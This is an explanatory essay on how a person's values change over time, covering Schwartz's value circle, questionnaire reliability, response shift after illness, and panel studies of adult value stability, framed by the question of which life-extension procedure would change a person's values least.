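# How a person's values change over time, and what counts as the smallest change

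## What values are and what it means for them to change

A person's values are the broad goals they consider important across many situations, such as security, honesty or freedom. Most of an adult's values stay fairly stable, but their priorities shift with age, with a move to another country, under persuasion, and sometimes with illness or its treatment. Psychologists measure these shifts with questionnaires. Philosophers argue over how much a person's outlook can change before they count as someone else. Decision theorists argue over which values should guide a choice that will change the chooser's values. These problems all arise in proposals to extend a person's life beyond that of an ordinary body by preserving the brain, replacing its neurons a few at a time or running a computer model of it. Any of these procedures might change what the person cares about, so someone choosing among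 them has reason to ask which would change it least.

### A donor who stopped giving

A woman who gave a tenth of her income to charity at 25 may give nothing at 40 without any change in her values. She may have come to believe that the charities she supported achieve little. Her circumstances may have changed, because she now has two children, a mortgage and a parent who needs paid care. Or she may suffer from weakness of will, judging every January that she ought to give but never setting up the payment. Her values have changed if she instead cares less about helping strangers, compared with other things, than she did at 25.

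Some people stop donating even though their values have hardly changed. *The community's conception of value drifting*, a post on an online forum for people who try to do good effectively, mentions donors who took a pay cut to work directly for a cause and donors who always planned to do most of their giving early.

The woman's bank statements cannot show whether her values have changed, because her spending depends on her beliefs as well as her values. As a made-up example, suppose she gives one weight to helping strangers and another to her household's comfort, then multiplies each weight by the good she believes the money would do there. The weights represent her values, and the numbers she multiplies them by represent her beliefs about what the money can do in her present situation.

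| | Strangers: weight × good done | Household: weight × good done | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 25 | 0.5 × 8 = 4.0 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | Gives |
| At 40, new beliefs | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | Keeps the money |
| At 40, new circumstances | 0.5 × 8 = 4.0 | 0.5 × 10 = 5.0 | Keeps the money |
| At 40, weakness of will | 0.5 × 8 = 4.0 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | Keeps it, though giving comes out ahead |
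| At 40, new values | 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 | Keeps the money |

An observer who sees only what she does with the money cannot tell which number changed. As Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues note in *Preference Change*, most models of rational action assume that preferences change only when beliefs do, which rules out the last row of the table. Their own model drops that assumption and lets preferences change when unforeseen possibilities come to light, or when nobody can specify or measure any change in belief. Parenthood at 40 could easily be a case of either.

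### Values, preferences, traits and moods

A preference is a ranking of one particular option or outcome above another. The woman's preference for keeping the money depends on both her values and her beliefs, so a change in her beliefs can reverse it without any change in her values. (The meaning of "preference" varies between disciplines, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.) Values are more general. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) treats them as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life.

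Many psychologists class values as a kind of belief. Milton Rokeach, whose 1970s theory shaped the field, defined a value as an enduring belief that some way of acting or some state of life is preferable to its opposite. Values differ from ordinary beliefs, such as "this charity saves few lives", because they are about what is worth pursuing rather than how things are, as in "saving lives matters more than comfort".

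*Psychology and Value* (Steinert, 2023), a survey of the psychological literature, also distinguishes values from attitudes, goals and personality traits. An attitude is a judgement about a specific object, such as a political party, whereas a value applies wherever it is relevant. A person can reach a goal but never finishes being fair, although fairness may shape the goals they set. A personality trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel and act in certain ways, while a value concerns what a person finds important, so a timid man can prize courage. People also cite their values to justify their actions but seldom cite their traits, though a trait may explain an action.

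Short moods are easier to rule out as changes in values. Someone who spends a week feeling that nothing is worth doing has not necessarily stopped valuing her friends. A depression that lasts for years is a harder case, because the loss of interest then has some of the breadth and persistence of a change in values.

People also value some things for their own sake and others as a means. Rokeach built his theory on a version of this distinction. He listed 18 "terminal" values, which are desirable end-states such as self-respect and pleasure, and 18 "instrumental" values, which are ways of behaving such as politeness and courage. If the donor valued giving only because it helped people, and then learned that it didn't, she still values helping people and has only stopped valuing one means of doing it. If she valued being a generous person for its own sake, giving up generosity is a change in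 her deeper values.

In principle one could find out by asking her whether she would still want to give if her gifts helped nobody, but few people can answer such a question reliably. Someone may care about honesty both for itself and because it earns trust, and may never have faced a situation that separated the two reasons. Introspection is also a weak guide because, as Schwartz writes in *Understanding values*, values rarely influence everyday decisions consciously and tend to enter awareness when an action brings two cherished values into conflict. Some cases are also hard to classify. A student says that financial security means little to her, takes a badly paid job after graduating, and finds that it means a good deal. Perhaps her values changed, or perhaps she had misdescribed them all along. The forum post on value drifting reserves the word "drift" for changes in fundamental values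 and excludes corrections of the second sort, but a commenter there replied that no sharp boundary divides fundamental values from surface ones. The commenter seems right about actual people, so any measure of value change has to tolerate some imprecision here.

### Schwartz's circle

To say how far a person's values have moved, we need a map of possible values. Psychologists most often use the one developed by Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He starts from three things every human group must do: meet its members' biological needs, coordinate their actions, and survive. Because these requirements are universal, he argues, people everywhere should recognise the goals that answer them. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) gives both his original list of ten basic values and a later list of nineteen. The table lists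 the values in their order around a circle, so the values in the first and last rows are neighbours.

| Higher-order group | Basic value and its goal | Narrower values in the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction: independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation: excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation |
| Between openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism: one's own pleasure | Hedonism |
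| Self-enhancement | Achievement: success by social standards | Achievement |
| Self-enhancement | Power: control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Between self-enhancement and conservation | (none) | Face: guarding one's public image |
| Conservation | Security: safety and stability | Personal; societal |
| Conservation | Tradition: keeping up customs and religion | Tradition |
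| Conservation | Conformity: not upsetting others or breaking rules | Rules; interpersonal |
| Between conservation and self-transcendence | (none) | Humility |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence: the welfare of people close to one | Caring; dependability |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism: the welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

Neighbouring values are compatible, meaning that a single action can often serve both, while values on opposite sides conflict. These oppositions form two axes. One contrasts openness to change (independence and novelty) with conservation (order and self-restraint). The other contrasts self-enhancement (one's own success and standing) with self-transcendence (the welfare of others). The donor's shift from strangers to household may be a move from universalism to its neighbour, benevolence, or to security, which is further away,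 so it does not fit neatly along either axis.

If this arrangement is right, when a trait or habit correlates positively with one value, its correlation with the others should fall steadily in both directions around the ring. Religiosity usually fits this pattern, with its strongest positive correlation with tradition and its weakest or most negative with hedonism.

Schwartz compares the ring to the spectrum of colours because each value shades into the next, and where to draw the borders is a matter of convenience. The nineteen-value version draws more borders because the broad categories were hiding differences. When researchers in Italy, Spain and Germany split security in two, they found that concern for the stability of society strongly predicted a belief that immigration does harm, while concern for one's own safety did not. Similarly, the link between self-direction and the personality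 trait of openness came entirely from the part of self-direction about freedom of thought.

Schwartz and colleagues tested the nineteen values on 6,059 people in ten countries. The data supported treating all nineteen as distinct and mostly supported their predicted order, though nearly two thirds of the participants were university students. *Measuring the refined theory of individual values in 49 cultural groups* (2022) found the predicted order again, and the questionnaire measured fifteen of the nineteen values reliably in the vast majority of groups. Results were less consistent within single samples. Schwartz reports that all nineteen values were distinct in 65 per cent of 90 samples. The evidence is therefore stronger for the overall circular order of the values than for the boundary between any two neighbouring values.

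Where the borders between values are drawn still affects what counts as a change. If a man once cared most about equality and now cares most about wild nature, his score on the ten-value list may be the same, because that list counts both as universalism. His scores on the nineteen-value list, which separates the two, will have changed a good deal.

### Why importance is relative

Value priorities are the importance a person gives to each value relative to the others. For most purposes they are more informative than the absolute importance of any one value, because choices set values against each other. In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues give the example of an employee whose superior asks for something objectionable. Complying serves conformity and security but violates self-direction, and refusing does the reverse. Knowing that the employee thinks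 self-direction important is not enough to predict the outcome, because the employee may think conformity more important still. Freedom and obedience conflict because the two motives so often lead to opposite actions, even though, as the paper points out, the words are not opposites in the dictionary.

A value can therefore become a lower priority without becoming less important in itself. Helping strangers may matter to the donor as much as it ever did, but if her children's security now matters far more to her than anything did at 25, her priorities have changed, and her giving will change with them. Conversely, someone who came to rate every value one point higher would have the same priorities as before.

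Part of this is arithmetic. If each value is expressed as a distance above or below the person's own average, the distances add up to zero, so a rise in one value requires a fall in at least one other. The fall could come anywhere, and it is an empirical finding that opposed values tend to move in opposite directions. The circle would also have been compatible with much less orderly change. Schwartz observes that people can also live with competing values by pursuing them at different times and in different settings. A lawyer, for example, might seek promotion all week and volunteer on Sundays. Priorities also don't have to form a strict ranking. Rokeach held that a person could rank every value above or below every other, whereas Schwartz allows ties.

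### "Value drift"

A change in values over time is commonly called value drift. LessWrong's *Value drift*, a reference entry on a forum about reasoning and AI, applies the term to both people and AI systems, though it was probably first used for AI systems. Omohundro (2008) argued that software able to modify itself would be very careful about changing the internal description of its goals. Such a system judges each option by its current goals, and by that standard a careless edit would be disastrous, because its successor would pursue different goals for the rest of its existence.

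From there the phrase seems to have passed to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, some of whom pledge a tenth of their income. Its members worried that much of the good a 25-year-old hopes to do lies decades ahead, by which time they may no longer want to do it. In *Concrete ways to reduce risks of value drift and lifestyle drift*, Darius Meissner distinguished value drift, an internal change in which a person stops seeing helping others as a priority or loses the motivation to do it effectively, from lifestyle drift. He used the latter term for a change in external circumstances that makes the old values hard to act on, such as spending heavily on a larger house, a fancier wedding or more travel.

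The distinction is sound and matches the donor's second and fourth explanations, but the examples fit it badly. Unlike a parent's illness, which is a circumstance, a larger house is usually a choice, and a person who chooses it over giving may well have changed priorities first.

Meissner's definition also counts only losses of altruism, a habit the post on value drifting objects to. Its author complains that people in the movement never describe someone who becomes more altruistic as having drifted, and that they often treat leaving the community as a change of values. A commenter called "value drift" a scary, alien term for what most people would call changing priorities, and compared it to meaning to go to the gym, then taking a phone call, going to work and ending the day in front of the television. The complaint about tone is fair, but the person in front of the television still wants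 to have gone to the gym, as the post's author replied, and failed to follow through. "Changing priorities" covers both that person and a donor who no longer wants to give, and those are the two cases that most need separate names.

In the neutral sense, value drift is any change in a person's values over time, whether or not it is chosen or an improvement. *Value drift*, the effective altruism movement's reference page on the EA Forum, acknowledges that drift can be desirable, since people may grow wiser. The neutral sense includes changes that result from thinking through and settling a conflict between two values, as well as changes caused by a blow to the head.

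Assuming the donor's values did change, it also leaves two questions open. The first is how her change over fifteen years compares with how much other people's values change, both over an ordinary life and under unusual pressures. The second is which change counts as the smallest in the sense that matters, when some change is unavoidable and a person can choose only which one to undergo. A slight loss of concern for strangers might alter her life more than a complete reshuffling of values she seldom acts on.

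## Telling real change from measurement error

If the donor had filled in a values questionnaire at 25 and again at 40, her scores would almost certainly have differed. They would also have differed if she had filled it in twice in the same month, because people misread items, answer in a hurry, or hesitate between two boxes and tick a different one the second time. Psychologists need to know how large a difference these errors produce before they can say that her values changed. They also need some assurance that she understood the questions the same way both times.

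### How the Portrait Values Questionnaire works

Psychologists who use Schwartz's circle often measure values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a scoping review, found that versions of this questionnaire performed best among the instruments it compared. Respondents read short descriptions of other people and rate how similar each one is to them on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". An example for achievement, given in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023), describes a woman who cares a great deal about succeeding and would like others to notice what she has done. Researchers average the answers for each value, and a high score means the value is important to the respondent. The version in the European Social Survey has 21 portraits, three for universalism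 and two for each of the other nine values. Longer versions have 40 or 57.

The portraits never identify values as the topic. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2003) recommends this indirect method partly because people with little schooling find it easier than rating abstract words such as "equality". He also has respondents compare the portrait with themselves, rather than the reverse, because someone who starts from herself may think of many things that the portrait leaves out and so overlook the value she shares with it.

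Some people mark nearly every portrait as similar to them, while others stay near the middle of the scale. Researchers usually correct for this by centring, which means subtracting each person's average from each of their scores. Suppose one woman gives security a 6 and achievement a 5, with an average of 5 across all the portraits, and another gives them 4 and 3, with an average of 3. Their raw scores are two points apart, but both women rate security one point above their own average and achievement equal to it, so they have the same priorities on these two values.

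Centring can remove real information. In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, Borg and Bardi (2016) found that a person's average rating correlated at 0.978 or more with the single dimension that accounts for the most variation in people's answers, so centring removes nearly all of that dimension. They argue that some of this variation is real, because some people are more guided by values in general than others are. However, a simulation by Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, showed that centring gives more accurate scores under some conditions. For studying change in one person, it seems best to keep both the raw and the centred scores. If a long depression led the donor to mark every portrait one point lower, her centred scores would not change, and a researcher who looked only at those would miss that she had come to care less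 about everything.

Short questionnaires are also fairly unreliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than error, so it runs from 0 to 1. One way to estimate it is to check how closely the items for a single value agree. Using this method, Schwartz reports average reliabilities of 0.57 for the 21-portrait version, 0.64 for the 40-portrait version and 0.77 for the 57-portrait version, when each measures ten values. The figures are low partly because the items for each value are meant to cover different sides of it. The items for power, for example, cover both wealth and authority.

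Categories this broad can hide differences within them, as with the man who turned from equality to wild nature. According to PsyPost's *How your personal values change as you age*, a large study found that older people valued respect more than younger people did but valued behaving properly less, although both count as conformity.

Another way to estimate reliability is to give people the same questionnaire again after a short interval and correlate the results. For the ten values, Schwartz reports correlations between 0.66 and 0.88 among students in Israel retested after two weeks, and between 0.62 and 0.82 among students in Germany retested after six. After two weeks, people may remember their earlier answers, which makes the questionnaire look more reliable than it is. It can also look less reliable than it is after six weeks, because a few people's values may really have changed.

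### Three kinds of stability

"Her values were stable" can mean several things. Mean-level change is change over time in a group's average score on a value. Rank-order stability is how far people keep their position relative to one another on a value, measured by correlating their scores at two times. Profile stability is how far one person's ordering of values stays the same, often measured by correlating that person's ten scores at one time with their ten scores at another.

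The table shows centred scores for security at ages 25 and 40 for three invented people, Ines, Paul and Wanda, each with a different history. In this example, each person's other values keep the same order relative to one another.

| | Ines | Paul | Wanda | Mean-level change | Rank-order correlation | Each person's own ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All become more cautious | −1.5 → 1.0 | −1.2 → 1.3 | −0.9 → 1.6 | +2.5 | 1.0 | Security goes from last to first for all three |
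| Small shifts | 1.0 → 1.6 | 1.3 → 1.3 | 1.6 → 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | Security stays first for all three |
| Opposite conversions | −1.5 → 1.5 | 0 → 0 | 1.5 → −1.5 | 0 | −1.0 | Reshuffled for Ines and Wanda, unchanged for Paul |

When all three become more cautious, rank-order stability is perfect even though each person's top value has changed. The small shifts give the lowest possible rank-order correlation, although nobody's priorities have changed. In the last history, the group average stays the same because Ines and Wanda change by the same amount in opposite directions.

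Rank-order correlations vary a good deal from value to value. Smallenbroek and colleagues cite an Australian study in which the two-year correlations ranged from 0.26 for power to 0.58 for self-direction.

For someone deciding whether to undergo a procedure, profile stability is usually the most relevant of the three, because it concerns one person's priorities and can be measured without a group. But it is easy to overestimate, because people in most countries broadly agree about which values matter most, so even two strangers' profiles tend to correlate positively. A high correlation between the donor's profiles at 25 and 40 is therefore informative only if it is well above the correlation between her profile and other people's.

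### Two calculations

Measurement error makes rank-order stability look lower than it is. If a value had not changed in anyone, the correlation between two measurements of it would not be 1 but about equal to the reliability of the questionnaire. To correct for this, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With an observed correlation of 0.60 and a reliability of 0.75 at both times:

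0.60 ÷ √(0.75 × 0.75) = 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.80

The true correlation is then 0.80, so people kept their positions much better than the raw figure suggested.

The correction requires an accurate estimate of reliability. Using the shortest questionnaire's average reliability of 0.57 gives 0.60 ÷ 0.57 = 1.05, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. The estimate is probably too low because it is based on agreement between items, and the items in each scale differ on purpose. The formula also assumes that a person's errors on the two occasions are unrelated. If someone misreads the same portrait in the same way each time, her values will look more stable than they are.

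The correction applies to groups. For an individual, the usual tool is the reliable change index, which the psychologists Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax set out in 1991 to tell whether a psychotherapy patient had improved by more than measurement error alone would produce. Suppose a value's scores have a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1 and a reliability of 0.80.

1. The typical error in one score is 1 × √(1 − 0.80) = 0.447.
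2. A change score contains the errors of two measurements, so its typical error is 0.447 × √2 = 0.632.
3. Random error stays within 1.96 times that amount 95 per cent of the time, and 1.96 × 0.632 = 1.24.

A person's score must move by about 1.24 points before a researcher can tell the change from measurement error at the 95 per cent level.

Schwartz's figures make it possible to do the same sum for a real questionnaire. The standard deviation for security among a group of Israeli students was 1.05. With the Israeli retest reliability of 0.88, a student's security score would have to move about 1.0 point on the six-point scale. With the German figure of 0.70 it would have to move about 1.6 points, which is more than one and a half steps on every security item. (Combining an Israeli spread with a German reliability is rough, but it shows how much the answer depends on the reliability.)

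A smaller change may still be real, but measurement error could also have produced it. Errors largely average out in a group, so an average shift of 0.1 among a thousand people would be about five times what error alone would cause, although a shift of that size in any one person would be undetectable.

False alarms are also a problem when there are many values to check. Someone whose values have not changed has a 5 per cent chance of crossing the threshold on any one value. If the errors are independent, she has about a 40 per cent chance of crossing it on at least one of ten values.

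Repeated measurement makes smaller changes detectable. If a person fills in the questionnaire four times before a procedure and four times afterwards, and the errors on different occasions are unrelated, comparing the two averages instead of two single scores halves the smallest change that can be told apart from measurement error, from 1.24 to 0.62. A larger change might still be ordinary drift, which would have happened over the same period without the procedure.

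### When the questions come to mean something else

Averaging reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the error that arises when a person's understanding of the questions shifts in one direction. Health researchers encountered this problem when people with serious illnesses rated their quality of life about as highly as healthy people did. In 1999 Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz (not the Schwartz of the value circle) gave a general account of response shift, the way illness can change how patients answer. They distinguished three kinds, in which patients recalibrate the scale, reorder their priorities or redefine the concept being measured.

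Recalibration is a change in the standard a person uses to rate something. A patient who once called a sore back severe pain may call it mild after a major operation. Similarly, a man who joins a religious order may begin to compare himself with the monks around him and mark the portrait of a helpful person as only "a little like me". His score falls, although he cares about helping people as much as he ever did.

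Reordering is the only kind of change that is plainly a change of values. For example, a father who put his career above his family might put his family first after a heart attack.

Redefinition is harder to classify. A woman who took "success" to mean promotion may, after a stroke, take it to mean walking to the shop without help. She may have the same general goal and be applying it to a new task, or she may have stopped caring about her standing with other people but still use the word. Her achievement score could stay the same in either case.

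Researchers have several ways to separate the three. One is the "then-test", in which patients rate their present state after treatment and also re-rate how they were before it. They presumably use the same standard for both ratings because they give them on the same day, so the difference between the new rating of the past and the one they gave before treatment estimates the recalibration. But people forget, and they tend to reconstruct the past to fit what they believe has happened to them. A patient who is sure that surgery changed her may remember her former self as more different from her present self than it really was.

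Interviewers can also ask patients to name the areas of life that matter most to them and to divide a fixed amount of weight among those areas. If the weights change, the patient has probably reordered their priorities. If the same label now covers different things, the patient has redefined it. This method is slow, but it works for one person at a time.

Statisticians can look for all three in questionnaire data from large groups. In 2005 Frans Oort proposed a method that treats several answers as signs of one underlying quality. He takes it as redefinition when an item becomes a sign of a different quality, as reordering when the link between the item and the quality grows stronger or weaker, and as recalibration when the average answer changes but the underlying quality does not. The method can only find shifts that many people share, and the strength of a link is an indirect guide to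 what people care about. It also can't be used on one person's answers before and after an operation, where the then-test and the interview are the practical options.

### Whether changed answers last

A person may also really change her mind and then change it back. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) devised a test that separates temporary changes like this from lasting ones. In their "active updating" model, people start from their last answer and revise it, so a change carries over into later answers. In their "settled dispositions" model, people have a fixed tendency and depart from it only for a while.

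The two models make different predictions when the same people answer a question three times. If changes last, the second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does. If people always return to a baseline, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. Kiley and Vaisey wrote the prediction as

y₃ = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁]

where y₁, y₂ and y₃ are a person's three answers, α is a constant, and β measures how predictable the third answer is overall. The weight φ is the important number. It is 0.5 when the first two answers predict equally well, and it rises towards 1 as changes become more lasting.

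They applied the test to 183 items from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Between 2006 and 2014, the survey ran panels that questioned the same people three times over four years. Most estimates of φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6, and they found no evidence of lasting change in 75 items, about 40 per cent.

On one survey item, 2,259 people said in three separate interviews whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Between the first and second interviews, 257 of them switched answers. If all of these switches had been noise or passing moods, about half of the switchers, or 129 people, would have repeated their new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the 18 extra people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. That count is probably a little low. If everyone who truly changed kept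 the new answer and half of the other switchers repeated it by chance, then 37 people truly changed, which is still under 2 per cent of the sample.

Lasting change was more common in behaviour with outside support, such as going to church or belonging to a political party, than in private attitudes. It was also more common in views on gay rights, an issue on which political leaders shifted their positions in those years. Some apparent exceptions to this pattern had another cause. In the 2008–2012 panel, φ for confidence in the executive branch was 0.95, but the president had changed between the first two interviews, so people were judging a different administration.

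*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), by the same two researchers, fits models to all three answers instead of only predicting the last. Analysing each panel separately gave 536 sets of data. The settled model fitted better in 71 per cent of these and the updating model in 16 per cent, with the rest inconclusive. The updating model fitted better in every panel for only three items: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun finding is reassuring for the method, since a gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it.

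The test cannot distinguish measurement error from short-lived change, because both pull φ towards 0.5. It also cannot detect a shift that moves everyone equally, because the constant absorbs it. The data cover only four years, and most of the items concern opinions and habits, not broad values.

*Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch 2023) used longer surveys and found lasting change on most items. But *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, found that lasting change averaged only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. They conclude that the disagreement arose because earlier researchers asked whether people change and not how much.

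One follow-up is not enough when measuring a person's values before and after a procedure, because an answer that has changed a month later may change back by the end of the year.

### Repeated moral judgements

People's answers are unstable when they make particular moral choices, as well as when they fill in questionnaires about general values. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied this instability because designers of AI systems often collect people's moral preferences once and treat them as fixed. They showed members of the public pairs of imaginary kidney patients and asked which patient should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed on eight features, such as the number of children who depended on them, the years of life they stood to gain and their past violent crimes.

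Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled so that people would not recognise the repeats. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They did so least often when nearly all the features favoured one patient, and most often when some features favoured each. This is roughly what we would expect if people's values were constant but they found close calls difficult.

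The researchers also fitted a model to each person's choices in each session, to estimate how much weight the person gave to each feature. Models from sessions further apart in time tended to agree less, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers then split the 404 participants at the median in two ways, by how steady their answers were and by how steady their models were. Of these, 147 were steady on both measures, 153 were unsteady on both, and 104 were steady on only one.

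People in the steadiest group came to rely more heavily on the feature they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues point out that tiredness could explain this, since attending to one feature takes less effort than weighing eight. The participants may instead have worked out what they thought by making the choices, which would be a considered change. Because the record of choices is the same in both cases, the researchers conclude that they would also need to ask people for their reasons.

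The study lasted at most two weeks and used invented patients, so it cannot show how moral views change over years. But it indicates how much a person's choices vary when their values have probably changed very little.

### Choices, behaviour and other people's reports

Self-reports are cheap and cover the whole circle of values, but people may claim values that they do not act on. Schwartz answers this objection with evidence that scores relate in the predicted ways to voting, choice of occupation, religious observance and other behaviour. He also cites studies in Finland and Israel in which people who liked to present themselves well did not rate values as more important than others did. Both findings compare different people at one time, so they do not show that a person's behaviour changes when her score does. A patient who badly wants her doctors to declare her unchanged also has a motive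 to repeat her earlier answers, which the volunteers in those studies lacked.

Researchers can measure values with choices that make people give something up. In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, participants filled in the values questionnaire and also divided points between themselves and a stranger nine times. Such a task can reveal selfishness in someone who describes herself as generous. But it covers only a small part of the circle of values, and her choices also depend on beliefs, such as what she thinks the stranger deserves.

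Everyday behaviour has higher stakes and goes on for longer, but habit, money and other people keep it from changing. A man who has lost his faith may attend church for years because his friends are there, so the change wouldn't show in a record of his attendance. Conversely, the donor could stop giving for any of the reasons in the first section. Behaviour is most informative when it changes while the person's circumstances and beliefs stay much the same.

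Relatives and close friends see a person in many situations and may notice a change that she cannot, for instance if a brain disease has damaged her ability to judge herself. But they cannot see her motives directly, and they may confuse a change in how she treats them with a change in what she cares about. A husband who knows that his wife has had a brain operation will be watching for differences and may find them in moods that he would have ignored a year before. If he rates her values two or three times before the operation, researchers at least learn how much his ratings vary when nothing has happened to her.

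## How values change in ordinary adult life

Over ten years, most adults keep roughly the same values in roughly the same order. The average importance of each value shifts only a little, and most of the shift comes before 40. Individuals change in different directions, so their changes partly cancel out in the average, and one person can change much more than the group does. The evidence comes mainly from panel studies, in which researchers ask the same people the same questions every few years.

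### The panel studies

Psychologists have studied how adults' values change since the 1930s, when Lowell Kelly gave a values questionnaire to engaged couples. He tested them again about twenty years later. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) compares his twenty-year correlations with one-year correlations and concludes that values are not perfectly stable. Measurement error lowers both sets of correlations, so only the difference between them points to real change.

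More recent panel studies use Schwartz's values or similar ones. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, tested 270 Italians aged 20 to 28 three times, at four-year intervals. How participants ranked relative to one another on the values became more stable with age. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and also found high stability. The exception was conservation among women, which was most stable at age 50 and less stable afterwards.

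Smallenbroek and colleagues had the longest records, from two German panels, one of peace activists and one of the general population. Two teams have analysed the Dutch LISS panel. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) included only people who had answered in all seven rounds. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) included everyone aged 25 to 70 who had answered at least once.

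| Study | People | Length | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vecchione and colleagues | 270 Italians | 8 years, 3 tests | Portraits | Average correlation 0.69 over the first four years, 0.77 over the next four |
| Smallenbroek and colleagues, activists | 242 Germans, about 28 at the start | 18 years, 6 tests | Ten values, one rating each | Correlations of 0.48 to 0.69 over three and a half years |
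| Smallenbroek and colleagues, general population | 7,833 Germans, about 21 in 1990 | 26 years, 8 tests | Life goals on a four-point scale | Correlations of 0.32 to 0.72 over two to nine years |
| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 | 12 years, 7 tests | Ratings of Rokeach's values | Average correlation 0.53 between neighbouring tests, 0.44 over 12 years |
| Smallenbroek and Stanciu | 10,860 Dutch people | Up to 11 years, 3 tests on average | The same ratings, grouped differently | Average changes of 0.02 standard deviations a year or less |

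The Dutch may be no more changeable than the Italians, even though their correlations are lower. Leijen and colleagues had only one item each for stimulation and power, and short scales lower correlations. Comparing the two Dutch figures with each other is more informative. The correlation was 0.53 between neighbouring tests, which were two years apart on average, and 0.44 after twelve years. If lasting change had caused the whole drop to 0.53 and had continued at that rate, the correlation after twelve years would have been close to zero. Most of the initial drop must therefore come from measurement error and short-lived changes, and lasting change must be much slower.

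The same problem affects a claim in the other two long studies, by Smallenbroek and colleagues and by Smallenbroek and Stanciu. Both report that about half of the variation in scores is between one person's answers at different times, and take this as evidence that adults' values change. But that half also includes differences caused by misreading a question. Steady individual trends accounted for only 1 to 2 per cent of the variation in the Dutch data and 3 to 10 per cent in the German data.

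Profile stability was also fairly high. Over the twelve years of the Dutch study, it was above 0.70 for half the participants and below 0.47 for a quarter of them. Millennials had the lowest average (0.48) and baby-boomers the highest (0.64). These figures probably overstate how stable each person's own values are, because they include the ordering that most people share. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (2025), for example, the teenagers' average profile stability was 0.66, but it fell to 0.45 when the researchers counted only what was distinctive about each teenager's ordering.

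### Which way values move

In the German general population, people came to care more about others and stability, and less about success and adventure. Among people without a degree, openness to change and self-enhancement each fell by an estimated 0.7 standard deviations over 26 years, while conservation rose by nearly 0.6 and self-transcendence by 0.3, measured roughly against the spread of scores in 1990. Most of the change happened between the mid-twenties and mid-thirties.

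The rise in conservation is hard to interpret because the survey measured conservation by how important people said it was to have children and a happy relationship. A student of 21 might well answer differently at 45, with two children, even if she cared no more about order or tradition. The activists' questionnaire did cover social order, politeness and respect for tradition, and their conservation scores also rose, by half a point on a nine-point scale over 18 years. Their openness to change dipped in their thirties and had recovered by their mid-forties, so a study that stopped when they were 38 would have reported a decline.

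Smallenbroek and Stanciu found that people's values in the Netherlands changed little on average. Universalism rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year, while stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.015. Conformity and benevolence tended to rise in younger adults but fall in older ones, so the stereotype that people grow more conventional fitted only the younger participants. Men and women changed at similar rates on most values.

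Leijen and colleagues also found that younger people changed most. Their estimates imply that, over twelve years, Millennial women without higher education came to value stimulation about half a point less on a seven-point scale. But the sample contained only 106 Millennials and fewer than a quarter of the people who had answered the values questions in 2008. People who stay in a panel for twelve years may lead steadier lives than those who leave.

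The two Dutch analyses differ on self-direction, which rose in all but the oldest generation in the first and stayed level in the second. This may be because Leijen and colleagues counted "freedom" as part of self-direction and "wisdom" as part of universalism, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu did the reverse. Members of both teams have since tested a common set of scales for eight of Schwartz's ten values in *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* (Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues, 2025).

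### Ageing, generation and historical period

If 70-year-olds care more about security than 30-year-olds do, they may have come to care more about it as they aged, or they may have cared more all their lives because they grew up in harder times. A cross-sectional survey, which is taken at one time, cannot distinguish these explanations, because everyone's age follows from their year of birth.

Repeating the survey adds a third possible influence, the events of the years in between. Suppose the importance of a value depends on all three:

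importance = a × age + p × year of survey + g × year of birth

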